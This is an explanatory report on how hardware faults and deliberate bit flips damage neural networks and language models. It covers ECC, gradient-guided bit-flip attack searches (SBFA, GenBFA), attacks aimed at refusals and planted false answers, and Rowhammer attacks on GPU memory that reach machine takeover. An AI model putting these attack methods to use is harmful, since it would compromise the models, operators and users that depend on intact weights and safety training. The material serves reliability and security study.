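# Hardware faults in neural networks: from attacks on accuracy to the safety behaviour of deployed models

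## What is a hardware fault, and how does it reach a neural network?

A hardware fault is a physical error in a chip or memory that changes a stored value or a computation. Computers store every number as a row of bits, each a 0 or a 1, and the simplest fault is a bit flip, which turns a 0 into a 1 or a 1 into a 0. Radiation, heat, unstable voltage, ageing and manufacturing defects all cause faults, and attackers can cause them on purpose. A neural network consists almost entirely of stored numbers, often billions of them, and it computes with whatever values the memory returns. After a flip, the network usually keeps producing output, which may be unchanged, slightly different, wrong, or gibberish.

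Most research measures how much faults lower a network's accuracy. In large language models, the networks behind chatbots and software agents, faults might also affect safety behaviour. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests and follow an operator's rules, and the results of that training are stored in the same memory, as the same kind of numbers, as the model's knowledge of grammar or chemistry.

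### Where the numbers sit

Weights are numbers that are set during training and stay fixed while the network is in use. Activations are the intermediate results the network computes from a particular input. Most language models are transformers, which pass tokens (words and word fragments) through a stack of similar blocks. *Demystifying the Resilience of Large Language Model Inference* (Sun, Coalson and colleagues, 2025) describes each block as having an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron, a small network that processes the result. Both parts mostly multiply activations by tables of weights. In Llama 2 7B, a model with about seven billion weights, the layers that do this multiplication account for 94% of the computation on a text of 1,024 tokens.

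These calculations normally run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many small calculations at the same time. The weights are stored in the GPU's main memory, called DRAM, which holds each bit as an electric charge. On their way to the arithmetic units, the weights pass through caches, which are small, fast memories on the chip that hold copies of recently used data. They then move into registers, which supply the arithmetic units directly.

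While writing a response, a model also fills a KV cache. The attention part computes two sets of numbers, keys and values, from each token and uses them again for every later token, so the serving software stores them instead of recomputing them. The cache grows with the text and can take up a large share of GPU memory, as Huang, Di and Li (2026) note in *Not All Errors Are Equal*. In their tests, memory faults in the cache reduced accuracy less than memory faults in the weights.

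How long a fault lasts depends on where it occurs. A wrong weight in main memory affects every request until someone reloads the model. A wrong copy in a cache or register disappears when other data replaces it. A wrong activation lasts the shortest time, because the next step of the computation uses it and discards it, as Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM-PRISM*. Its effects can last longer, because it can leave wrong keys and values in the KV cache or change a token that the model then uses to generate later ones.

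A flip in the KV cache often outlasts the conversation in which it occurs, because serving programs share cached text between users. Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026), in *From Token Changes to Task Failures*, studied vLLM, a program for serving language models. When many requests begin with the same text, such as a system prompt containing an operator's standing instructions, vLLM keeps one copy of the cached numbers for all of them. It never rewrites a full block of that cache or checks it for damage. In one large provider's records, 99% of cached blocks were last used within 97 seconds, but some blocks of system prompts stayed in use for up to 20 hours, during which a single flip could affect every user of an application.

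### How a number becomes bits

The damage from a flip also depends on which bit it hits. BF16, a common 16-bit format for language models, has one sign bit *s*, eight exponent bits *e* and seven mantissa bits *m*. The sign makes the number positive or negative, the exponent sets its scale, and the mantissa gives its digits. For ordinary values,

value = (−1)^s × 2^(e − 127) × 1.m

where "1.m" is a binary fraction with an unwritten 1 in front. Take 0.15625, which equals 1.25 × 2^(−3). Its sign bit is 0, its exponent is 124 (01111100 in binary) and its mantissa is 0100000, so memory holds 0 01111100 0100000. One flip in those sixteen bits can do any of the following:

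| Flipped bit | Resulting value |
|---|---|
| None | 0.15625 |
| Lowest mantissa bit | about 0.1572 |
| Highest mantissa bit | 0.21875 |
| Sign bit | −0.15625 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 0.3125 |
| Second-highest exponent bit | about 8.5 × 10^(−21) |
| Highest exponent bit | about 5.3 × 10^37 |

*RangeGuard* (Ko, Yeon and colleagues, 2026) gives a general rule for how far a bit flip moves a value. A mantissa flip moves it by at most half its size, and a sign flip by exactly twice its size. A flip in exponent bit *p*, counting from zero at the low end, multiplies or divides the value by 2^(2^p). In the exponent, a flip from 0 to 1 enlarges the number, possibly without any useful bound, while a flip from 1 to 0 shrinks it towards zero, so the error cannot exceed the original value. Every number smaller than 2 in magnitude has a 0 in the top exponent bit, so a flip there always goes from 0 to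 1, the dangerous direction. A flip can also produce an exponent of all ones, which stands for infinity or "not a number".

FP16, the older 16-bit format, has five exponent bits and ten mantissa bits. It is more precise but covers a narrower range, so the worst flip is milder and turns the same 0.15625 into 10,240. INT8 has no exponent. It stores a whole number from −128 to 127, which the software multiplies by a shared scale. With a scale of 0.01, 0.15625 is stored as 16, which represents 0.16, and flipping the top bit turns it into −112, or −1.12. That is a serious error for one weight, but no flip of a stored INT8 number can produce anything like 10^37. However, the scale is usually a floating-point number, and a flip there changes every weight that shares it.

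### Transient, intermittent and permanent faults

A transient fault happens once and leaves the hardware intact. Its causes include high-energy particles, electromagnetic interference, and brief swings in voltage or temperature. Although the event is brief, the error can persist, since a flipped bit in a stored weight stays wrong until something overwrites it.

A permanent fault is a lasting defect in the hardware. Tyagi and colleagues, several of whom work at the GPU maker NVIDIA, trace such defects to flawed chips that pass factory tests, weak structures that fail early in a chip's life, and gradual wear. The simplest example is a stuck bit, a point in the circuit that always reads 0 (or always reads 1). Intermittent faults come from similar defects but appear only under certain conditions. For example, a worn circuit path may be too slow at one voltage or clock speed but work correctly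 at another.

The balance between these types matters when interpreting experiments, because Tyagi and colleagues find that most earlier studies of deep learning simulated transient faults. In DRAM, at least, permanent and intermittent faults increasingly overshadow transient ones as manufacturers shrink the cells, according to Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) in *Cerberus*. Because researchers can rarely obtain a suitably defective chip, *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) simulated intermittent faults in software.

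Many simulations also flip one bit at a time. Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, call single flips the most common form of transient fault. However, *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) reports that single-bit flips were a minority of the flip patterns in a very detailed simulation of a GPU's logic circuits. The two findings may be compatible, since a fault that starts at one point in a circuit can spread before the circuit outputs a wrong value. In memory, neighbouring DRAM cells share support circuits, and Kim and colleagues note that one failed circuit in DDR5, the current standard for ordinary computer memory, can corrupt up to 16 bits in a single access. Flipping a single random bit is therefore a convenient test, but it doesn't represent many real faults well.

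Attackers can also cause hardware faults deliberately. Rowhammer, for example, repeatedly accesses rows of DRAM cells until charge leaks from neighbouring rows and bits there flip. Researchers cause faults deliberately too, mostly in software, by changing a bit while a model runs, which is called fault injection. A targeted flip differs from a random one less in its physics than in its location, which someone has chosen for the particular damage it does. A model can survive nearly every random flip even if flipping any one of a handful of its billions of bits would ruin it.

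### What becomes of a fault

A physical fault can affect a program only if it changes something the program uses. Even then, according to *PHOENIX* (2026), a paper on recovering from faults during training, the error may have no effect, silently corrupt data, or crash the program. Chai and colleagues use a similar classification for language models. They call a fault masked if the output stays the same. They call it a detected uncorrectable error if the system detects a problem it cannot repair, which normally ends the program, and silent data corruption if the output is wrong and no hardware check reports anything.

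Papers disagree about what counts as a wrong output. Chai and colleagues count any token that differs from the fault-free output as silent corruption. On multiple-choice and mathematics tasks, Sun and colleagues count it only when the final answer is incorrect. If a fault makes a model write a different but equally good program, that is silent corruption under the stricter rule but not under a rule based on correctness. Such cases are common. Yamamoto and Matsuura found that only about 2% of the programs changed by their bit flips went from correct to incorrect. Rates of silent corruption from different papers are directly comparable only if the papers use the same definition.

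### How error-correcting memory works

The main protection for stored data is an error-correcting code (ECC). When the memory controller writes data, it computes a few check bits and stores them with the data as a codeword. When it reads the codeword back, it recomputes the check bits and compares them with the stored ones. This comparison produces a pattern of bits called the syndrome, which depends only on which bits have flipped and not on the data. If the syndrome is all zeros, the controller has found no error.

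The usual code is single-error-correcting, double-error-detecting (SECDED). In one common construction, each position in the codeword has a different syndrome with an odd number of ones. A single flipped bit produces the syndrome of its position, so the decoder can find and correct it. Two flipped bits produce the XOR of two different syndromes, which is nonzero and has an even number of ones, so the decoder can detect the error but not correct it.

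If one bit has flipped, the syndrome matches the pattern for that bit's position. The controller flips the bit back, so the error never reaches the program.

Two flips combine two patterns that each have an odd number of ones, so the result has an even number. It cannot be all zeros, because the two patterns differ, and it cannot match the pattern of any single position, because each of those has an odd number. The controller can therefore detect the error but cannot locate the flipped bits, so it reports a detected uncorrectable error.

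Three flips give an odd pattern again. If it matches the position of a fourth, correct bit, the controller flips that bit too, returns data with four wrong bits and reports success. If it matches no position, the controller reports an uncorrectable error as before.

How often three flips get through depends on the number of check bits. Kim and colleagues cite earlier work in which a SECDED code miscorrected about 55% of triple flips. That is close to the rate expected from the standard server-memory layout of eight check bits for 64 data bits, where the 72 bit positions use 72 of the 128 possible odd patterns. Ko and colleagues describe a larger code for modern GPUs, with 16 check bits for every 256 data bits. Its 272 positions use a tiny part of the 65,536 possible patterns, and it detects about 99.6% of errors that involve more than two flips. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) assumes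 a smaller codeword for NVIDIA's workstation cards, with eight check bits for 128 data bits. Such a code could not give the full SECDED guarantee, because its 136 positions would need 136 different odd patterns and eight check bits supply only 128. The codeword with 256 data bits seems the better guess, but the choice greatly affects any estimate of silent errors.

On data-centre GPUs, a detected uncorrectable error ends the affected program. The driver then takes the faulty section of memory out of use, and the GPU swaps in a spare row at its next reset, according to NVIDIA's memory-error guide (2023). Some smaller on-chip memories also have SECDED protection, while others have only a parity bit, which can detect a single flipped bit but not correct it.

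Sun and colleagues flipped two bits at a time in their memory tests because ECC cannot correct a double flip. But SECDED detects double flips, and the GPU would normally stop the program. Their memory results therefore describe what a model does if the corrupted data reaches it, which should seldom happen on a card with working ECC.

Memory checks do not catch faults in arithmetic. If a circuit multiplies two correct numbers and gets the wrong product, the memory controller computes check bits for the wrong product, and every later check passes. *TrainSDC* (2026), a study of faults during training, treats computation errors as harder to detect than storage errors because they leave no lasting trace in the hardware.

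### GDDR and HBM

GPUs use two main families of DRAM. GDDR comes as separate chips on the circuit board around the GPU. Gaming and workstation cards use it, as do some cheaper data-centre cards. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory layers connected by vertical wires through the silicon, and it sits in the same package as the GPU. The large data-centre GPUs that train and serve most big models use HBM.

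Stacking memory chips makes memory faster but less reliable. Ko and colleagues list heat, mechanical stress and defects in the vertical wires among the hazards. To compensate, HBM3 has ECC inside the memory itself, which can correct a cluster of up to 16 bits before the data leaves the stack. The GPU's own ECC must handle faults that the internal ECC cannot reach, such as those in the vertical wires.

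Owners of GDDR6 cards can switch ECC off to gain memory and speed, and Yamamoto and Matsuura report that some cloud providers leave it off by default. The newer GDDR7 has built-in ECC that is always on, according to the Ukrainian news site Mezha. Researchers have used Rowhammer to flip bits on several GDDR6 cards, and on one of them, NVIDIA's RTX A6000, even with ECC on, but nobody has yet shown such flips on a GPU with HBM. A result from a workstation card with ECC off therefore does not by itself show that the same attack would work on a data-centre GPU.

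### Ability and safety behaviour

Ability is how well a model does its ordinary tasks, measured by accuracy or task success. Safety behaviour is refusing harmful requests, following a policy, resisting instructions that a third party plants in the model's input, and avoiding harmful actions.

Ko and colleagues give an example of a model that lost ability without becoming unsafe in any meaningful sense. They flipped bits at random in the top exponent position of Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, averaging well under one flip per trial. In one of 100 trials, accuracy on four-way multiple-choice questions fell to about the level of guessing.

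In a contrasting example, Yamamoto and Matsuura ran Qwen3-8B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, as a support assistant for a software firm, with instructions to decline all requests for medical advice. Then they flipped the top mantissa bit of one number in the cached instructions. In a few cases the model began with the required refusal but gave medical information anyway, for instance linking a stiff neck to the user's pillow. The reply was fluent and in the right format, and broke only the rule on medical advice.

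The example illustrates such a failure but does not show that faults are especially likely to cause it. All the failures occurred on two of the 89 requests, and the same flips also spoiled some ordinary programming answers at a broadly similar rate. Safety loss is selective only if safety behaviour falls by more than the loss of ability explains, in outputs that are still coherent. Coherence matters because a model that produces only gibberish no longer refuses anything, and a careless scoring rule could record that as a collapse of its safety training, even though the model no longer helps anyone do harm.

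It is an open question whether realistic faults cause selective safety loss. An attacker who can choose which bit to flip might cause it deliberately, but flips caused by heat, radiation and worn circuits are not targeted, and ECC corrects many of them. It is also unclear whether anyone would notice the loss. Users quickly complain about a model that writes gibberish, but a model that codes as well as before and complies with one in every few hundred requests it should refuse would pass an accuracy test.

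## How can one flipped bit destroy a network's accuracy?

A flipped bit destroys a network's accuracy when the error it creates outweighs most of what the network computes correctly. How large the error can be depends on the number format. FP16 stores a weight of about 0.1 as 0 01011 1001100110. Flipping the top mantissa bit changes the weight to about 0.069, an error that seldom matters among millions of other weights. Flipping the top exponent bit changes it to about 6,550, because raising the exponent by 16 multiplies the value by 2^16, or 65,536. In BF16, which has three more exponent bits, the same flip multiplies the weight by 2^128, giving about 3.4 × 10^37.

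INT8 stores each weight as a whole number that is multiplied by a shared scale, so flipping one bit changes the weight by at most 128 times that scale. Software commonly sets the scale to the largest weight in a table divided by 127. If the largest weight is 0.5, flipping the top bit of 0.1 gives about −0.41, which is badly wrong but no larger in magnitude than weights already in the table.

### From one weight to every output

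Each output of a layer is a weighted sum of the layer's inputs:

y_j = w_j1·x_1 + w_j2·x_2 + … + w_jn·x_n

If the weight w_ji changes by Δw, then y_j changes by Δw · x_i, and the layer's other outputs stay the same. Suppose x_i is 0.5 and the layer's outputs are normally about 1 in size. The FP16 weight of 0.1 adds 0.05 to y_j before the exponent flip and about 3,276 after it.

The next layer spreads the error, because each of its outputs depends on every output of the previous layer. If its weights are also around 0.1, the error adds a term of roughly 330 to each of its sums, while the correct part of each sum, with 4,096 inputs of size 1 and mixed signs, comes to about 6. The pattern of these large terms depends on the next layer's weights and hardly at all on the input, so the network ends up with nearly the same numbers for every picture or prompt. A classifier therefore gives nearly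 every picture the same label.

Most transformers rescale their activations to a standard overall size before each attention part and each perceptron, but this doesn't fix the problem. If 4,095 activations are about 1 and one is 3,276, the rescaling divides them all by about 51, so the oversized value becomes 64 and the others shrink to about 0.02. Each block also adds its results to a running set of numbers that it passes on, so later blocks keep receiving the error.

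In BF16, results can exceed the format's range. Its largest finite value is about 3.4 × 10^38, so multiplying the corrupted weight by an activation slightly above 10 gives infinity. Further arithmetic can turn infinity into "not a number" (NaN), and anything computed from NaN is also NaN.

Some oversized weights do no harm. If x_i is zero for an input, the corrupted weight adds nothing to the sum. The network may also remove the error in the next step, depending on which activation function it applies to the sums.

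### Single flips in image classifiers

Hong, Frigo and colleagues (2019), in *Terminal Brain Damage*, measured how common such weights were in 19 image classifiers. The networks stored their weights in 32-bit floating point, which has the same eight exponent bits as BF16. The measure of damage was the relative accuracy drop:

(accuracy before − accuracy after) / accuracy before

A weight counted as vulnerable if it had at least one bit that, when flipped, lowered accuracy by more than 10%. In 18 of the 19 networks, between 40% and 51% of the weights were vulnerable. Every network also had at least one weight in which flipping a single bit removed over 90% of the accuracy.

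Hong and colleagues flipped each bit of every weight in eight small networks that recognise handwritten digits. Doing the same for VGG16, which has 138 million weights, would have taken about 942 days, so for the largest networks they flipped only the top exponent bit in random samples of 20,000 weights.

The results closely fit the explanation that oversized values are the cause. In the five networks for which the paper reports the direction of the flip, every damaging flip went from 0 to 1, including all 1,185,964 in a version of the AlexNet classifier. Flips in the top exponent bit caused most of the damage, since the next few exponent bits are already 1 in weights of ordinary size and so cannot flip from 0 to 1.

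The vulnerable share is about one half because most of the networks used ReLU, an activation function that passes positive numbers on and replaces negative ones with zero. A huge positive weight usually produces a huge positive sum, which ReLU passes on, while a huge negative weight usually produces a negative sum, which ReLU sets to zero. When Hong and colleagues replaced ReLU with a function that lets negative numbers through, the vulnerable share in one digit classifier rose from 50% to 99%. When they used a version of ReLU that caps activations at 6, the share in AlexNet fell from 47% to 3%. These experiments are the most convincing in the paper because they change what happens to the oversized value after it arises.

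A vulnerable weight usually has only one or two dangerous bits out of 32. Hong and colleagues estimate that flipping a random bit in VGG16 has about a 1.3% chance of doing serious damage, even though 42% of the network's weights are vulnerable.

They also found that low-precision weights were much safer. In a digit classifier, such formats cut the vulnerable share from 50% to 1–2%.

### Why gradients find sensitive weights

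*Bit-Flip Attack* (Rakin, He and Fan, 2019) showed that a network with 8-bit weights could still fail badly if an attacker chose the right bits to flip. Its main example was ResNet-18, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. Flipping 13 of the network's 93 million weight bits lowered its accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1%, the same as random guessing. Flipping 100 random bits lowered it by less than 1%.

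The attack has to find weights where an ordinary-sized error does unusual harm, because flipping one bit of an 8-bit weight can't produce an enormous number. Testing every bit would mean running the network 93 million times, so the attack uses gradients to estimate the harm from every flip at once.

The loss, L, is a number that measures how far a network's answers are from the correct ones. The gradient of the loss with respect to a weight, g, is the rate at which the loss changes as that weight changes. For a small change in the weight,

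ΔL ≈ g · Δw

The bit's position and current value determine the weight change Δw exactly, so an attacker who has the gradient g can estimate the harm of any flip by multiplying g by Δw. Backpropagation, the algorithm used in training, computes g for every weight in one forward and one backward pass through the network. The attacker uses these gradients to raise the loss instead of lowering it as training does.

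The gradient also has a structure that explains which weights are sensitive. For the weight w_ji in the sum above,

g = x_i · (rate at which the loss changes with y_j)

A weight is sensitive if it multiplies a large activation or if its output strongly affects the final answer. An error of 0.5 in a weight that multiplies an activation of 1,000 changes the sum by 500, so a small error in a weight can do about as much damage as an exponent flip that makes a weight enormous. Errors can also grow as they pass through the network, so several flips together can do far more damage than any one of them alone.

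The gradient estimate is reliable only for small changes, and many flips are large. Attack studies therefore use gradients to shortlist flips, then run the network with those flips to measure their actual effects. Training also pushes the average gradient towards zero, so a trained network may have small gradients even at very important weights.

Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv (2025), in *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization*, deal with this by adding the next term of the approximation:

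ΔL ≈ g · Δw + ½ · H · (Δw)²

Here H is the curvature, which measures how quickly the gradient changes. Flipping the sign of a weight changes it by −2w, so if g is close to zero, the loss rises by about 2 · H · w². If the curvature is also similar across a layer, the most sensitive weights are the largest in magnitude, and they can be found without data or running the network. These assumptions are rough, but the rule works well in practice. It works even better when the search covers only the early layers, presumably because every later layer then processes the error.

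### One flip in a language model

Language models have far more weights than these classifiers, and researchers once expected this redundancy to protect them. That expectation weakened in 2024, when Das and colleagues published GenBFA, an attack that disabled an 8-bit Llama 3 model with three bit flips. In *SBFA*, Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2025) did the same with one flip.

The tests covered seven open models with 1.7 to 14 billion weights and two benchmarks. MMLU consists of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects, and SST-2 asks whether a piece of text is positive or negative. The table gives accuracy before and after the attack, in per cent. Each attack flipped one bit unless the table gives another number.

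| Model | MMLU, BF16 | SST-2, BF16 | MMLU, INT8 | SST-2, INT8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71 → 0 | 94 → 0 | 63 → 0 | 93 → 0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 53 → 0 | 83 → 0 | 48 → 0 | 83 → 0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 69 → 0 | 92 → 0 | 71 → 0 | 97 → 0 (3 flips) |
| Qwen3-8B | 70 → 0 | 95 → 0 | 67 → 5 | 96 → 0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 77 → 0 | 96 → 0 | 79 → 8 | 95 → 0 |
| Gemma3-12B | 72 → 0 | 96 → 0 | 64 → 4 (5 flips) | 98 → 43 (7 flips) |
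| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 68 → 0 | 89 → 0 | 69 → 0 | 86 → 0 |

The INT8 columns cover only attacks on the 8-bit weights. The software that produced these models leaves a few small tables in 16-bit floating point. When the search could also target those tables, one bit flip reduced every model's accuracy to below chance. Gemma3-12B, the most resistant model in the INT8 columns, then fell from 98% to 0% accuracy on SST-2.

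Guo and colleagues allowed only flips that kept a weight within the normal range of its layer, so enormous weights cannot explain these results. In their example, a layer has weights between −1 and 1, and one of them is 0.5 in FP16. Flipping its sign bit is allowed because the result is −0.5, but flipping its top exponent bit is not, because the result would be 32,768. They scored each weight by the size of its gradient times the largest allowed change, then tested the best 100 candidates.

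The range rule was meant to make the damage harder to spot, but it also made the attack work better. Without it, a gradient search on the older Qwen-1.8B kept choosing flips that produced extreme values. The run stopped with a numerical error at the fourth flip, when accuracy on SST-2 was still 73%. With the full SBFA method, a single flip reduced the same model's accuracy to zero.

In BF16, between 7 and 62 of the 100 candidate bits could each push a model's accuracy below the level of guessing. These counts are minimums, since the search tested only its shortlist. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, many of the bits were in one table of weights near the start of the model. When Guo and colleagues excluded that table and searched again, they still found 18 flips that each ruined the model.

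*Rotated Robustness* (2026) reached a similar result by working backwards from trials in which many random flips had wrecked OPT-125M, a small language model with 8-bit weights. It isolated individual flips, each of which reproduced the collapse on its own.

Galil and colleagues tested models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. On 50 problems from the mathematics benchmark MATH-500, flipping two sign bits cut the accuracy of Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking from 78% to 0%. Two smaller models needed between 4 and 32 sign flips for a similar drop, depending on the search method. Flipping one well-chosen exponent bit in each of the three models also reduced its accuracy to 0%.

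The result for the 30-billion-weight model is surprising because the model sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks, or experts. The two flips were in different experts, so many tokens should have avoided the damage. Galil and colleagues suggest that the damaged experts corrupt the model's internal record of the prompt, and that attention then carries the corruption to every later token. In a related run with one exponent flip, the response was gibberish from its first token, although its first several tokens had not passed through the damaged expert.

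In *Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?*, Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025) make the stronger claim that flipping one bit in a stored model file cut accuracy from 73.5% to 0%. The paper gives too little detail about its models and scoring to add much to the evidence from Guo and Galil.

### How typical is a collapse?

Guo and colleagues looked for the worst flip they could find and reported the best of three runs. Their result shows that such bits exist, but not how often a suspicious-looking bit turns out to be dangerous. Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026) give a better idea of how often in *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs*. They used each of five existing search methods, not including SBFA, to pick 64 bits in each of three older open models, then flipped the 960 bits one at a time in 8-bit weights.

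About 78% of the flips reduced the model's MMLU accuracy by less than a tenth, and 13% reduced it by half or more. Nearly all of the severe cases were in Mistral-7B, and only three were in Gemma-2-2B. The search method mattered as much as the model. On Mistral-7B, 62 of the 64 flips chosen by one method reduced accuracy by at least half, compared with one of the 64 chosen by another.

These methods mostly look for sets of bits that do damage together, so testing the bits one at a time somewhat understates their effectiveness. Still, a failed search is weak evidence that a model is robust. Guo and colleagues cite an earlier gradient attack that flipped 500 sign bits in Qwen-1.8B and left its accuracy on SST-2 at 94%, although flipping any one of at least 70 other bits in the model could ruin it.

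How bad a collapse looks also depends on the scoring rule. One method selected 64 bits in Llama-2-7B. Flipping one of them raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, from about 8 to over 1,000 in 61 cases, but halved accuracy on MMLU in only one. In 60 cases, at least 90% of the model's preferred answers were not one of the letters A to D, so the accuracy score must have compared only those four letters and ignored what the model would have written. Under that rule, a ruined model still scores about 25% by chance, which is slightly more than half of Llama-2-7B's original 47%. Guo and colleagues required the output to match the correct answer exactly, so a model can score 0% on questions where guessing would score 25%.

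### What the attacks assume

Most of these attacks assume that the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients from them. Anyone can download an open model's weights and search for bits to flip. The full SBFA search for Qwen3-14B took about 18 minutes on one data-centre GPU. Companies can prevent attackers from running this search by keeping their weights private.

Some methods find damaging bits with less information. The simplest method of Galil and colleagues needs access to the stored weights, but it uses no data and never runs the model. *Invisible Hands* (2025) describes a search that uses neither gradients nor examples of the victim's task, and the bits it finds also damage the same model when it is used for other tasks. Wang and colleagues took bit positions found in language models and reused them in vision-language models, which answer questions about images and are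 often built on a public language model. They did not search again, even though further training may have changed the weights. All 64 positions that one method found in Llama-2-7B reduced the accuracy of the three vision-language models built on it by at least half.

Every attack also assumes that the attacker can choose which bit to flip. Yan and colleagues report causing their flip physically, through rapid memory accesses. In the other language-model experiments above, the researchers used software to change exactly the bit they wanted, so they did not have to overcome error-correcting memory or find a memory cell that would physically flip. Yamamoto and Matsuura call such work "software studies under ideal bit targeting", and Wang and colleagues explicitly leave physical flips out of scope. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) showed that physical flips are possible in some cases,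 using image classifiers on a graphics card. But simulating a flip at the worst possible bit measures how fragile the model is and gives very little information about how likely that flip is on real hardware.

The test sets are also small, with 100 questions per evaluation in SBFA and 50 in the tests of reasoning models. That is plenty to establish a fall from 77% to 0%, but would be too few to detect a slight change in behaviour.

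### Accuracy and safety behaviour

MMLU, SST-2 and MATH-500 test ability and don't test refusals, so a score of zero on them doesn't directly measure safety behaviour. The damaged models' outputs suggest that there was often little behaviour left to measure. After two sign flips, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking wrote "I'm going to help you with the solution" over and over. Many of the damaged models in the study by Wang and colleagues ranked a line break or blank space above any answer.

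The damage also depends on the loss function used to search for the flips. *SilentStriker* (2025) reports that GenBFA's flips produce gibberish that users would notice at once, and instead searches for flips that lower performance while keeping the text fluent. *TFL* (Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan, 2026) used fewer than 50 flips to plant chosen false answers, such as the wrong first president of the United States, with much less effect on unrelated questions. The attack PrisonBreak targeted refusals. All these results come from flips selected for a purpose, and a search that maximises wrong answers is not designed to find the bits on which refusals depend.

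Yan and colleagues report harmful output from single bit flips, but the same flips cut average accuracy to about 5%, compared with 57% after random flips. Because the flips also removed so much ability, the result cannot count as a selective loss of safety.

A flip can also change a model's behaviour without reducing its accuracy much. On Llama-2-7B, Wang and colleagues found at least 14 flips that each made the model give the same answer, usually "A", to more than half of the MMLU questions while reducing its accuracy by less than a tenth. All of these damaged models would have passed an accuracy test with a 10% threshold, and nobody tested how they responded to harmful requests.

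## Have such attacks worked on real hardware?

Yes, researchers have flipped bits in the memory of real graphics cards by running an ordinary program, and a single flip cut an image classifier's accuracy to the level of random guessing. In 2026, researchers also used such flips to take over the whole computer. These attacks have so far worked only on cards with GDDR6 memory, and before August 2026 all of them needed error correction (ECC) to be off. On a small USB accelerator, an electromagnetic pulse from a nearby coil has done similar damage to a neural network.

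### How Rowhammer flips a bit

A DRAM chip arranges its cells in rows. To read a cell, the chip must activate the whole row, and each activation makes a little charge leak from nearby rows. Normally the leak is harmless, because the chip regularly refreshes every row by restoring its charge. NVIDIA's RTX A6000, the graphics card that researchers have attacked most, refreshes each row about every 23 milliseconds. But if a program activates a row often enough between two refreshes, a weak cell nearby can lose so much charge that its bit flips. Some cells use charge to represent 1 and others 0, so bits can flip in either direction.

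The attacking program reads only its own memory. Operating systems and drivers stop programs from accessing each other's data, but charge leaks between neighbouring memory cells regardless of which program's data they hold.

The number of activations needed for a flip, called the Rowhammer threshold, has fallen as memory cells have shrunk. In *GPUHammer*, Lin and colleagues cite measurements of 139,000 activations for DDR3 (an older type of memory), 10,000 for its successor DDR4, and 4,800 for a low-power version used in phones and laptops. Manufacturers have responded with a defence inside the chip that tracks heavily used rows and refreshes their neighbours early. It can track only a limited number of rows, and attackers have repeatedly found ways round it.

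An attacker can flip only bits stored in weak memory cells. These cells occur at different places in different chips, and each usually flips in only one direction. The attacker has to find them first, and the victim's data then has to be stored in one of them.

*DeepHammer*, published in 2020 by Fan Yao, Adnan Siraj Rakin and Deliang Fan, used Rowhammer to physically flip a chain of chosen bits in ordinary computer memory. Rakin and Fan had worked on *Bit-Flip Attack*, the 2019 study in which 13 simulated flips ruined an image classifier.

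### GPUHammer: eight flips on a graphics card

GPUHammer, from the University of Toronto, was the first attack to flip bits on a separate graphics card. Graphics memory is a difficult target because each access takes about four times as long as in a CPU's memory, and its rows are refreshed more often. A simple attack therefore can't access a row enough times between refreshes to flip a bit. GPUHammer overcomes this by using many GPU threads at once.

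Lin and colleagues tested an A6000 workstation card and a laptop RTX 3080, both with GDDR6, and an A100 data-centre card with HBM2e, all with ECC off. On each card they attacked four banks, which are sections of memory with their own rows, for about 30 hours per bank. The A6000 had eight bit flips, each in a different row, in four banks that make up only about 1% of its 48 gigabytes. Six bits flipped from 0 to 1 and two from 1 to 0, and the weakest cells flipped after about 12,300 activations. The other two cards had no flips.

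The group then used four of the 0-to-1 flips against five image classifiers with FP16 weights: AlexNet, VGG16, ResNet50, DenseNet161 and InceptionV3. The attacker's program and the victim's ran alternately on the same card. A weak cell's position in memory determined which bit of a 16-bit weight flipped, but the weight itself was random. For each flip and network, the group made 50 attempts, each hitting a different weight, and reported the most damaging one. The table gives top-1 accuracy, the percentage of images for which the network's top prediction is correct.

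| Bit that flipped | ResNet50 | Average of five networks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.26 | 71.26 |
| Top exponent bit (first weak cell) | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Top exponent bit (second weak cell) | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Lowest mantissa bit | 80.24 | 71.24 |
| A higher mantissa bit | 80.24 | 71.24 |

Taking the best of 50 attempts slightly exaggerates how reliable the attack is. With one of the exponent flips, the average relative accuracy drop was 20% after two attempts and over 99% after eight. That roughly fits the simulations by Hong and colleagues, in which nearly half the weights of such classifiers were vulnerable. The mantissa flips never lowered any network's accuracy by more than 0.08 percentage points.

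These flips were partly targeted and partly random. The attackers could pick a weak cell that would flip a weight's top exponent bit, but they left the choice of weight to chance and needed no gradients.

The attack failed on 32-bit versions of the networks because none of the weak cells lined up with the top exponent bit of a 32-bit number. BF16, which is common in language models, has its top exponent bit in the same place as FP16, so the two damaging cells would hit that bit too. The experiments did not include a language model.

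ECC would have corrected all eight flips, since each was a single bit. NVIDIA confirmed the problem and in July 2025 advised customers to turn on system-level ECC, as TechRepublic's *NVIDIA Issues Advisory After Demo of First Rowhammer Attack on GPUs* reported. On the A6000, ECC takes about 6% of the memory and slows machine-learning programs by 3% to 10%.

### From a flipped bit to control of the machine

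GPUHammer could corrupt another user's data but did not let the attacker choose what to write there. Three attacks published in April 2026 removed that limit by targeting page tables instead of weights. A page table maps a program's addresses to physical memory, and a GPU keeps its page tables in the same memory as other data. If a flip makes one of the attacker's own entries point to a page table, the attacker's program can edit that table and give itself access to all of the GPU's memory.

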